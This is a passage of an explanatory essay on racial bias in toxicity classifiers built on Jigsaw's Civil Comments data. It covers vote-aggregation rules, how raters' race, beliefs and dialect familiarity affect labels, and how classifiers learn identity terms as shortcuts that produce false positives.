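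One rater's habits can also affect many comments. The panel sizes that Arhin and colleagues counted imply that the 8,899 raters cast at least 1,400 votes each on average. In HateXplain, a separate collection of social media posts with three raters each, one person voted on 5,730 posts, or 28%. If such a rater mistakes AAE for rudeness, the any-rater rule turns each mistake into a toxic label, while the majority rule does so only if at least one other rater makes the same mistake.

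### Which comments mention Black people

Raters also voted on identity mentions, so a researcher has to choose a rule for those votes before calculating any base rate. The counts behind the 32% include only comments in which at least half of the identity raters saw a reference to Black people. *Your fairness may vary* accepts any identity annotation and combines all racial groups into one.

The choice of rule matters when a comment refers to race indirectly. Suppose three in ten raters take a remark about "inner-city crime" to be about Black people. If four raters label the comment for identity, there is a 76% chance that at least one records a mention and a 35% chance that at least half do. The choice hardly matters for "The city elected its first Black mayor in November", because nearly every rater will see the reference.

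The half rule therefore favours explicit mentions and drops many coded ones. If coded remarks are often hostile, requiring only one rater would raise the base rate for comments about Black people. But it would also count accidental clicks as mentions. In the WILDS counts, 4,872 of 133,782 comments mention Black people by the half rule. If each of four raters ticked the wrong box 1% of the time, the one-rater rule would add about 5,100 comments that don't mention Black people. If these were toxic at the average rate for comments with identity ratings, they would lower the base rate from 32% to about 21%.

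The 1% is invented, and the direction of the real change is unknown. Comments about gender allow a partial test. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* keeps a comment only if its *female* and *male* values differ by more than 0.5, and doesn't count ties as toxic. It finds that 10.0% of the comments about women and 12.1% of those about men are toxic, compared with 13.8% and 15.4% in the WILDS counts. Both rates are more than three points lower under the stricter rules, but the gap between them is still about two points. Because both rules changed at once, we can't tell which mattered more.

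A word list can find identity mentions without rater votes. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* searched for 50 identity terms and found them in 247,581 comments, of which 11.9% were toxic. Reichert and colleagues counted a comment as mentioning an identity if any rater said it did, and 14.9% of those comments were toxic. Only some of the collection has identity ratings, so the two figures cover different sets of comments, and the three-point difference isn't due to the method alone.

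### Training on the different labels

During training, a classifier adjusts its scores to reduce a penalty. For a comment with label v and score s, the usual penalty is

−v log s − (1 − v) log(1 − s)

The training loss on a single comment is lowest when the classifier's score s equals the vote fraction v. Across many comments that look alike to the classifier, the best score is the average of their labels, so it depends on the rule that turns votes into labels. If each comment has five raters, and each rater independently has a probability p = 0.2 of calling it toxic, the best score is 0.20 with vote-fraction labels, 0.06 with majority labels and 0.67 with any-rater labels. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the classifier trained on any-rater labels would flag these comments.

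Vote fractions keep the original 10-point gap between the two groups in the first table, but a website that uses the scores must still choose a cut-off. This moves the choice of rule from the people who made the dataset to the people who use the classifier.

Wulczyn and colleagues compared models trained on vote fractions with models trained on majority labels, using their Wikipedia comments, each of which at least ten people had checked for personal attacks. They tried two kinds of simple model, each with either words or short strings of characters as input. The models trained on vote fractions did better in all four combinations.

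In the best pair of models, the correlation between ranking comments by score and by vote fraction was 0.59 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.68 for the one trained on vote fractions. That is not very surprising, since only the second model had seen the fractions. But the second model was also better at predicting the majority's verdict. It had a 96.6% chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless comment, compared with 95.9% for the first. A majority label treats a six–four vote like a unanimous one, and the model trained on fractions evidently learned something useful from the difference.

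Training on vote fractions instead of majority labels does not always improve accuracy. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained the language model BERT on HateXplain, whose raters labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. Accuracy was 69.1% with both methods. On posts that divided the raters, it was 57.9% with majority labels and 57.7% with fractions. Fractions did lower the model's average confidence in its wrong predictions on posts borderline between hateful and offensive, from 0.71 to 0.65.

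The two results are compatible. Three votes give a much rougher fraction than ten, and accuracy ignores a model's confidence, so a model scores no higher for predicting that a third of readers would disagree. Vote fractions seem to help most when many people rate each comment and the score itself matters, as it does with Perspective.

Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, tried a rule meant to be more sensitive to minority opinion. They had data science students, most of them from Eastern Europe, re-rate 1,983 comments from Jigsaw's first competition, usually with five students per comment. They labelled a comment non-toxic if it had at most one toxic vote and at least two non-toxic votes, and discarded it if it had two toxic votes and two or three non-toxic ones. A comment with a three–two vote for toxic still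 counted as toxic.

With five raters, this rule matches the majority rule except that it discards comments with two toxic votes instead of labelling them non-toxic. In the invented example, it would discard 7% of the first group and 20% of the second. Since comments about identity are more likely to divide raters, a rule like this could remove many of the comments that matter most for measuring racial bias.

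Their best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines the share of toxic comments a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The result shows that a model can learn the labels, but not that the rule is better than an ordinary majority vote, because Pachinger and colleagues trained no model on majority labels for comparison. Discarding close votes also made the test easier.

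Their rereading of disputed comments is more informative. They found that 46 of 60 comments voted toxic by three to two were matters of judgement, such as whether calling someone's edits "ridiculous" insults the editor. Only four were definitely not toxic. In a sample like this, most narrow votes reflect real disagreement, not mistakes by the losing side. They also reread 50 of the 155 comments that were toxic under Jigsaw's labels but neither toxic nor vulgar under the new ones, and judged 14 plainly harmless.

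In the master's thesis *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models*, Balayn (2018) used Jigsaw's Wikipedia ratings and found that majority labels bias a model towards the majority's opinions, and that modelling individual raters can reduce this bias. Balayn defines fairness as predicting each rater's view equally well. A model could meet this definition and still wrongly flag harmless comments about Black people if many raters would flag them too.

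Jigsaw later acknowledged that majority voting "discards meaningful information". For its competition on severity, it showed raters two comments and asked which was more toxic. This avoids the problem of raters having different thresholds for toxicity, but they often choose at random when both comments are harmless.

### Comparisons by race

No published study appears to compare majority, any-rater and vote-fraction labels by race on the Jigsaw data. Such a study would train the same classifier on each kind of label and compare its errors on comments that do and don't mention Black people. The experiments with vote fractions and with re-rated comments report results for whole collections or for raters, so they don't show which rule produces the fewest false positives on comments about race.

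Singer and colleagues come closest, testing methods of combining votes on a Jigsaw toxicity dataset and looking at the gap between two groups. But they analyse only majority voting and a Bayesian method that gives more weight to reliable raters. They then adjust the labels until the share of comments labelled toxic is nearly equal in both groups.

Equal shares are a poor target for comments about race. Singer and colleagues prove that raters who treat all comments the same way, regardless of group, can still produce unequal shares because the comments differ. If comments about Black people contain more real attacks, equalising the shares means labelling some attacks harmless or some harmless comments toxic.

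The data needed to compare these rules directly already exist. Jigsaw has released the individual votes behind Civil Comments, and Goyal and colleagues published 382,500 new ratings of 25,500 of its comments, an average of 15 each. They selected 8,500 comments that mention Black people and 8,500 that mention neither of the two identity groups in their study. They also controlled how toxic the sample was, so it can't give natural base rates. But a researcher could keep panel size constant by randomly drawing five votes per comment, then apply each rule to those votes and see how the gap between the two sets changes.

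## Whose judgement the label records

Raters' votes are used as a measure of harm to readers, but they miss a good deal of it. In one example from Civil Comments, a commenter on a crime story supposes it was just an oversight that the reporter didn't mention that the killer was Black and the victims white, and signs off "Jus' sayin'". When Goyal and colleagues had new raters judge this comment, all five African American raters called it toxic, while none of the five in the control group did.

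### From harm to a yes-or-no label

A Black reader of that comment may feel accused and leave, but Jigsaw's raters could only guess at such harm. On the rating form, which Goyal and colleagues reprint, they had to judge the effect on "a user". The form doesn't specify which user, so each rater has to imagine one, and many will imagine someone like themselves.

People are not very good at guessing what others will find offensive. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) had raters judge YouTube comments for themselves and then guess how people of other political leanings would judge them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Republicans' guesses about Democrats matched Democrats' own ratings at 0.14, and Democrats' guesses about Republicans scored 0.13. But Democrats agreed with one another at only 0.18, and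 Republicans at 0.14. The guesses fail partly because there is hardly a typical Democrat or Republican to guess about, and the "user" on Jigsaw's form is even less clearly defined.

Raters also did not see the conversation around each comment, and the effect of missing context varies. In Yue's comparison, raters who saw the preceding comment called far fewer replies toxic. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* instead found a higher proportion of toxic judgements when raters had context. In *ModelCitizens*, context led raters to judge some posts about Black people toxic that had looked harmless, while judgements of posts about Asian people more often changed to harmless. Raising or lowering every score would therefore not correct for the missing context.

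The form has a box for comments that are in a foreign language or incomprehensible for another reason, such as "gibberish" or "different dialect". A rater who can't follow a sentence in AAE can tick this box or vote based on a guess, and neither gives an informed judgement of the sentence.

A rater can also call a comment toxic without wanting it removed. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 Americans to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When these raters found a comment at least slightly toxic, they wanted it hidden from their own view only 37% of the time.

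Converting votes to a yes-or-no label discards who objected and how strongly. The crime-story comment is non-toxic by the control group's five votes but toxic by the African American raters' five. Raters often differ in how strongly they object. Muhumuza and colleagues found that raters disagreed on 48.7% of HateXplain's training posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, raters disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

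It's also unclear whether raters were giving their own opinion or applying a rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had three groups of 20 people judge the same 200 tweets for hate speech. They asked the first group for a personal opinion, gave the second detailed guidelines, and gave the third only a short definition. Agreement was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third, again on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. Jigsaw's form has a sentence or two for each level of toxicity and some worked examples, which is much closer to the short definition, so its raters were probably giving their own opinions most of the time, even though they all saw the same definition.

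### How Black raters judge comments about race

Goyal and colleagues recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments. A third of the comments mentioned Black people and a third mentioned LGBTQ people.

The table compares odds, meaning the chance that a rater applies a label divided by the chance that the rater doesn't. A figure below 1 means control raters were less likely to apply the label than the other pool.

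| Judgement | Control vs African American pool | Control vs LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If African American raters called 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.986 would put the control pool at 19.8%. The gap for threats is larger in relative terms, but threats are rare. The tests also seem to overstate statistical significance. The model seems to have had too few terms to adjust for each comment and rater, even though one person's ratings tend to be similar.

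An average difference near zero can hide large disagreements that cancel out. The African American and control pools differed by at least one point on the four-point toxicity scale on 12.4% of comments, in either direction about equally often. Some of these differences are due to chance. If raters were evenly split between "toxic" and "not toxic" on a comment, two panels of five from the same population would differ by a point or more 11% of the time. They would almost never differ that much on a comment that everyone finds harmless. A second control pool would have shown how much of the 12.4% is chance.

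The complete reversals are harder to attribute to chance. Even if each rater were equally likely to call a comment toxic or not, a complete reversal would happen only once in 512 times. One commenter sarcastically predicted that a man who shot two police officers would be called mentally ill and not a terrorist "because he's white". All five control raters called this toxic and no African American rater did. Goyal and colleagues picked such examples from the 100 largest differences, so they show that these reversals happen but not how often. In these two cases, the control raters called sarcasm about racism toxic but not an insinuation about Black criminals.

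*ModelCitizens* gives more evidence that raters sometimes see harm where members of the group being discussed don't. Its 828 raters judged 6,822 posts about eight groups, and each post got three ratings from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders saw harm more often than Black raters did in posts about Black people, but less often than Asian raters did in posts about Asian people. A language model wrote the original posts, and another wrote the conversations added to nearly two thirds of them, so the exact rates may not apply to real comments.

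Yet Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that Black raters judged anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). The results probably differ from those of *ModelCitizens* because Sap and colleagues chose posts that were anti-Black, whereas only 48% of the *ModelCitizens* posts about Black people counted as toxic. Outsiders may both underrate real contempt and mistake harmless remarks for contempt. In a mixed collection like Civil Comments, these two errors would largely cancel out, which would fit the tiny average difference that Goyal and colleagues found.

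### Racist beliefs and politics

Ratings of anti-Black posts are much more strongly related to raters' beliefs than to their race. Sap and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swearing, with no overlap. The raters then answered questions about their politics and attitudes. The scale for racist beliefs measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of racial minorities.

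| Rater characteristic | Correlation with rating anti-Black posts offensive | Correlation with rating them racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings. The difference between Black and white raters accounts for about 1%, though this is partly because only 13% of the raters were Black.

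Sap and colleagues then had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post, as in an ordinary labelling job. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower scores, but the relationship was weaker. One would expect this because each rater now answered only one question per attitude, which made the test noisier.

If people with racist beliefs rate anti-Black posts as less toxic, adding them to a panel makes false negatives more likely. Jigsaw's Civil Comments files have no column for raters' beliefs, so nobody can check how much this affected the labels.

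### Ratings of African American English

Sap and colleagues expected white raters to find AAE posts more offensive than Black raters did, but they found no significant difference in either study. Röttger and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that non-Black raters are more likely to call AAE toxic.

The finding is surprising but not very strong. About 83 of the 641 raters were Black, and they rated only five AAE posts. The measured gap was 0.14 standard deviations, but with so few Black raters, the true gap could plausibly exceed 0.3, about the size of the gap Sap and colleagues did detect for anti-Black posts. A rater's race is also a poor guide to whether they know the dialect, since many Black Americans don't speak AAE and some dislike it.

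Familiarity with a dialect seems to matter for reading emotion in it. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), agreement on which AAE tweets were angry was 0.71 among in-group raters and 0.50 among outsiders. A reader who mistakes ordinary AAE for anger could easily call it rude too, although anger and toxicity are different things.

Raters' politics were more clearly related to their ratings of AAE posts than their race was, but the relationship was weak. In the larger group of raters, racist beliefs correlated at 0.09 with rating AAE posts as racist, and no belief was significantly related to finding them offensive. In the second study, conservative raters scored AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. They were especially likely to call a post racist if it contained a reclaimed slur, meaning one that members of the targeted group use among themselves.

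Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters label AAE posts racist because they recognise the writer as probably Black and treat any reference to race as racist.

Swearing could explain part of the conservative effect. The AAE posts in the first study contained no swearing, but those in the second could contain it. Conservative raters in the first study also found swearing more offensive in posts without AAE. The evidence that conservatives dislike the dialect itself is therefore weaker than the second study suggests.

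### Why race is a poor guide to one person's vote

Kumar and colleagues estimated how each characteristic of a rater affects the odds of calling a random comment toxic, with the others held constant. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority multiplied the odds by 1.13, compared with 1.48 for having been a target of online abuse, 1.64 for being LGBTQ and 1.84 for considering religion very important. If a rater from the majority called 20% of comments toxic, an otherwise similar minority rater would call 22% toxic. If two raters differed only in how important religion was to them, the less religious one could call 20% toxic and the more religious one 32%.

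The "minority" category combines all minority groups, so these figures don't isolate Black raters. The comments were also not selected for being about race, the topic on which a rater's race should matter most.

Kumar and colleagues then adjusted the Perspective score at which a comment would be hidden. Replacing the general cut-off with one for each racial group did not help, as accuracy fell from 37% to 36%. Choosing one for each person raised accuracy to 68%, but that gain is less impressive than it looks. The general cut-off flagged so many comments that it was less accurate than a filter hiding nothing, which would have been right more than half the time. The personal cut-offs also seem to have been tested on the same 20 comments used to set them.

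*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) reports on models trained on votes from 5,002 of the same raters to predict each person's judgements. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Adding parts to the model for groups of raters did not significantly improve its predictions, and random groups worked just as well as real ones. The study covered gender, age, education and sexual orientation, but not race.

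In a later study that did include race, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings of qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. For raters already in the training data, demographic details improved the model's predictions, but each rater's identification number improved them much more. For new raters, demographic details barely improved the predictions. The model had mostly used unusual combinations of details to recognise individuals.

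Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, found that demographics guessed from raters' survey answers were about as useful for predicting toxicity ratings as the raters' real demographics. Knowing a rater's race seems to add little to a prediction that already uses the survey answers.

Other recent work does find differences by race. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised toxicity ratings to raters' ethnicity, particularly among African American raters, in every dataset it tests except Sap's. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) examines 44,813 hate speech ratings and finds that white and non-white raters responded to somewhat different cues. It warns against treating these responses as a fixed trait of either group.

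The two sets of findings are compatible. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) notes that studies often show that a characteristic matters without fully accounting for how much variation it explains. In Sap and colleagues' first study, the difference between Black and white raters of anti-Black posts was statistically significant, but a randomly chosen Black rater would have given a higher average score than a randomly chosen white rater only about 58% of the time. That difference is enough to shift the average of a large panel, but it does little to predict one person's vote.

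### Models trained on different raters' votes

Goyal and colleagues trained a BERT model on each pool's votes. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one.

| Test set | Control | African American | LGBTQ | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| HateCheck, a hate speech test | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
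| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.974 |

The model trained on African American raters' votes scored highest of the three on Civil Comments and lowest on HateCheck. Goyal and colleagues report one result per model, so small differences may be due to chance. The Civil Comments test uses Jigsaw's original labels, so a model would score lower for predictions that differ from the original raters' labels, even where those predictions were better.

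The different votes do seem to have affected the scores of individual comments. The control model gave 0.56 to a sarcastic comment that begins "Since all black people are the same", while the model trained on African American raters' votes gave it 0.25. For a comment that recites homicide statistics by race, the control model gave 0.18 and the second model 0.39. With a cut-off of 0.5, the control model would flag only the sarcastic comment, and the second model would flag neither.

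Recruiting raters from one group didn't reliably improve how the model handled sentences mentioning another. The model trained on African American raters' votes did better than the control model on harmless sentences containing "muslim" but worse on those containing "gay" or "queer".

*ModelCitizens* compared training labels more directly, using the votes of group members as the correct answers. A model trained on members' votes labelled 75.2% of posts correctly, compared with 74.9% for one trained on everyone's votes and 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' votes. The first model should have an advantage because the test measures agreement with members, but it labelled only about two more of the 669 test posts correctly than the model trained on everyone's votes. Adding members' votes to outsiders' votes gave nearly all the benefit of using members' votes alone.

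Perspective agreed with Black raters on 50.7% of the posts about Black people, about as often as a coin toss would. The test had only about 70 such posts, so the true figure could be more than ten points higher or lower.

In one part of their work, which they call a pilot study, Sap and colleagues examined whose judgements Perspective's scores resemble. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from people low in them, a difference just short of significance. This difference doesn't show that Perspective's scores reflect racist beliefs, because if people low in those beliefs give nearly every anti-Black post a high rating, their ratings vary little and the correlation will be low whatever scores Perspective gives.

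### What recruiting different raters can fix

Diverse recruitment can put members of a group on panels that would otherwise have none. African Americans made up 13.4% of the US population when Goyal and colleagues recruited their raters. If panels of four were drawn at random from that population, 56% would have no African American member and 9% would have two or more. Jigsaw can't use panels like these to learn how African American readers see a comment, however it counts the votes.

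Separate rater pools are most useful for comments about race, where Goyal and colleagues recommend them. Nobody in the control pool objected to the crime-story comment, so it would not have stood out there. Keeping each pool's votes in a separate column would preserve the disagreement. According to VentureBeat, Jigsaw has suggested weighting raters by background or expertise but left that to future work.

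Five African American raters can't represent the views of all African Americans, though. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of opinion on one comment takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, starts from the hypothesis that people within a community will disagree about posts containing them. A majority vote among raters from one community would hide that disagreement, just as it does in a general panel.

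Screening can also remove the views that recruitment was meant to add. The company that supplied Goyal and colleagues' raters gave candidates a 50-question test and took the highest scorers among those who got at least 75% right. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two identity groups, but it still favoured people who already agreed with the researchers about toxicity. The three pools of raters may therefore be more alike than the groups they came from.

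New raters would still have to guess how "a user" will react, and would still not see the conversation. Choosing raters by race also doesn't control for their beliefs, which mattered far more than race for anti-Black posts. Jigsaw could screen raters for racist beliefs, but it would then be deciding which political attitudes disqualify someone. Written guidelines involve a similar choice, but outsiders can at least read and dispute them. Recruiting the people whom comments attack also means paying them to read abuse about themselves. Goyal and colleagues limited this exposure by taking only 30% of their comments from those that Perspective scored above 0.6.

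For rating comments in AAE, knowing the dialect is a better qualification than race. A short language test could find raters of any race who know that "She be working late on Fridays" describes a habit. Better instructions would also help. Telling raters a tweet's likely dialect has reduced bias against AAE without eliminating it. As a first step, Jigsaw could stop listing "different dialect" beside "gibberish" in its instructions.

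## How a classifier turns a correlation into false positives

A toxicity classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce the error in its scores. No one specifies which words are hostile, so any word can gain weight if that reduces the error. The name of a group often gains weight because it helps the classifier identify toxic comments whose hostile wording it can't recognise.

### How a group's name gains weight

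The simplest classifiers have one weight for each word. They add up the weights of a comment's words and convert the total to a score, s, between 0 and 1. If the label v is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic, each comment changes the weights of all its words in proportion to

v − s

During training, a toxic comment raises the weights of its words and a harmless one lowers them, but the weights barely change if the comment already has the right score.

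Once "idiot" has a large weight, a toxic comment containing it scores close to 1 and stops affecting the weights of its other words. A toxic comment with no such word still scores low, so it keeps raising the weights of its words.

Much racist writing lacks slurs and distinctive keywords, and *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, notes that it often escapes detection for that reason. One of its examples ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin without using an insult or naming a race. The crime-story comment that ended "Jus' sayin'" also has no insult, but it names two races, and those names are among the few words that could raise its score. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) says that toxicity detectors often rely on swear words and identity mentions. *ToxiGen* (2022), which introduced a large set of machine-written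 statements about minorities, warns that models can use the link between mentions of minorities and toxic labels instead of the meaning of the text.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 comments that mention a group and 1,000 that don't. It recognises the insult in half of the toxic comments in each set, and no harmless comment contains an insult. The numbers are invented, and the gap between the two sets' shares of toxic comments is smaller than the real gap for comments about Black people.

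| | Mention the group | Don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with a known insult | 100 | 40 |
| Toxic, without a known insult | 100 | 40 |
| Harmless | 800 | 920 |
| Chance of toxicity without a known insult | 100 in 900, or 11% | 40 in 960, or 4% |
| Harmless comments flagged at a 10% threshold | 800 | 0 |

If the classifier gives no weight to the group's name, it scores every comment without a known insult at 7.5%, because 140 of those 1,860 comments are toxic. In training, the 100 toxic ones that name the group then raise the name's weight by 0.925 each, or 92 in total, while the 800 harmless ones lower it by 0.075 each, or 60 in total. The weight rises until these 900 comments score 11%, where both totals are 89.

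Using the name cuts the total penalty on the 2,000 comments by only about 3%. But training does not exclude small gains, and nothing in the penalty distinguishes a hostile word from one that merely appears near hostile language.

The resulting scores are accurate on average, since 11% of the comments that score 11% are toxic, and 4% of those that score 4% are. But a threshold of 10% produces a false positive rate of 100% for comments about the group and 0% for the others. Errors on toxic comments show the reverse pattern, because the classifier catches all 200 toxic comments about the group but misses 40 of the 80 other toxic comments.

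A 10% threshold would make sense for a site that considers missing a toxic comment nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one. With a 50% threshold, the classifier would flag no harmless comments in either set but would miss half of the toxic comments in each. The correlation causes unequal false positives only when the threshold falls between the two groups' scores.

Real classifiers can give harmless comments about race much higher scores than 11%. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 Civil Comments. The model scored "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" at 0.68 and "His skin is white like the Clintons" at 0.91. The original raters had judged both comments non-toxic, but a site using the usual threshold of 0.5 would flag them.

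Surana also found that scores were less accurate for comments that mention Black people. The average gap between the score and the actual share of toxic comments was 9.5 percentage points for these comments and 1 point for comments with no identity mention. Random variation alone could produce a gap of several points, because the test set had only 146 comments that mention Black people, divided into 15 score bands. If the difference isn't due to chance, real scores are less accurate than those in the example, which are accurate for both sets. The measure also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the scores were too high.

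### When the classifier recognises more of the hostility

The group's name helps the classifier only with toxic comments it can't otherwise recognise. Suppose the classifier in the example recognised the insults in 90% of toxic comments instead of half. Among comments with no recognised insult, 2.4% of those about the group would be toxic, compared with 0.9% of the others. A 10% threshold would then flag no harmless comments. If the classifier recognised every insult, the name would not improve its predictions.

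Tests of newer language models fit this explanation. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four models to classify sentences from HateCheck. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. However, the sentences differed between groups, and eight of the 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs. When Wang and Song compared 96 non-hateful sentences that differed only in the group they named, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, or three or four sentences. For the four models as a whole, gaps in false positives largely disappeared.

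Among the hateful sentences, two of the models missed hate against women more often than the same words aimed at other groups. The models worked from instructions, without training on Jigsaw's labels, and HateCheck's short sentences are easier to classify than an argument under a news story. The results show that a classifier can avoid treating a group's name as a sign of toxicity, but they don't show that a model trained on Civil Comments will.

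### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of rule a **shortcut**. Shortcuts do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, if most of the cows in an image classifier's training data are on grass, the classifier may learn to look for grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

Another of their examples is closer to the toxicity case. A program seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal marker in the image, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. The marker helped predict pneumonia in the same way that a group's name in Civil Comments helps predict whether a comment is labeled toxic.

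Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because developers usually take the test comments from the same dataset as the training comments. Both sets contain the same correlation, so a classifier that uses it scores better than one that doesn't. To expose the shortcut, developers need test comments in which a group's name doesn't predict toxicity, for example the same harmless sentence repeated with different groups' names.

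Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. With 20 times as many comments in the same proportions, the scores in the worked example would still be 11% and 4%. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that even very large datasets contain systematic biases.

### Short comments and rare harmless examples

In a short comment, a classifier has few words to score besides the identity term. In Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, a neural network trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Only the last word differs, so it accounts for the whole gap. A comment of about 51 words, the average that Vaidya and colleagues found in Civil Comments, has more room for friendly or neutral wording that lowers the score.

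Toxic comments tend to be short, so shortness itself can also raise a comment's score, and Dixon and colleagues found that their networks were sensitive to length. A short, harmless remark that names a group may therefore get a higher score both because it names the group and because it is short.

A shortage of harmless examples raises the score further. If the training data in the worked example had only 200 harmless comments about the group instead of 800, a comment about the group with no known insult would have a 100 in 300 chance of being toxic, or 33%. The classifier would give the group's name more weight because fewer harmless comments would offset the same hostile ones.

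The same shortage of harmless examples caused errors in the more complex networks that Dixon and colleagues trained. Such a network learns to interpret a group's name in context when training penalises its mistakes on harmless sentences that contain the name. With too few of these sentences, it has "no error signal" to force it to learn this.

### Why deleting the word is not enough

Removing the group's name before training can still leave unequal false positive rates, because other words are also more common in comments about the group. Suppose "police" appears in 60% of the example's comments about the group and 5% of the others, whether or not they are toxic. Of the comments without a known insult, 588 contain "police", and 62 of those, or 10.5%, are toxic. A classifier trained without the name and using a 10% threshold therefore flags 480 of the 800 harmless comments about the group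 and 46 of the 920 other harmless comments, for false positive rates of 60% and 5%.

The word "police" has become a proxy feature. Removing it too would still leave other words associated with the topic, and each deletion would take away some of the evidence the classifier needs to recognise real attacks.

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tried deletion on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They removed 25 identity words from the text and tested BERT on 12,500 New York Times articles that had contained such words, which they assumed were free of hate speech. The share of articles wrongly flagged fell from 22% to 10%, but the share of hateful Gab posts that BERT caught also fell, from 67% to 60%. Proxy features may explain many of the remaining false positives, but some could be BERT's usual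 errors on news text, since the study had no comparison set of articles about other subjects.

Garg and colleagues replaced 35 identity words with a single placeholder instead of deleting them. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then both received a toxicity score of 0.61. This was far higher than the harmless sentence about straight people had scored before, because the placeholder had taken on the toxicity associated with all the words it replaced. The method also made almost no difference to identity words outside the 35.

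### UNMASK

An association in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on Civil Comments by editing comments and measuring how the scores changed.

The researchers first showed GPT-4o small batches of comments without their labels and asked it for surface patterns, such as the presence of certain words. GPT-4o produced 1,695 candidates, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment. A second language model checked the code and the researchers merged duplicates, which left 223. They kept patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, then took the ten highest-ranked.

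Six of the ten patterns contained names of identity groups. In a simpler search, the ten single words most associated with toxicity were all insults, so the identity patterns were not the most obvious clues in the data.

The next classifiers tested were BERT and RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive initial training. Both were trained on about 269,000 comments. For each of the ten patterns, both classifiers labeled non-toxic comments "toxic" more often when the pattern was present. This is direct evidence of extra false positives, but comments with a pattern could also differ from the others in other ways.

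To isolate the patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o remove them from comments without changing how toxic the comments were. Code checked that the pattern was gone, and the second language model checked the label. The researchers then compared each classifier's estimated probability of toxicity before and after the edit.

| Pattern removed | Drop for BERT, in percentage points | Drop for RoBERTa |
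|---|---|---|
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Terms about racism or supremacy | 49.5 | 49.2 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | 48.5 | 47.8 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | 46.3 | 45.2 |
| Derogatory words such as "idiot" | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 | 40.1 |

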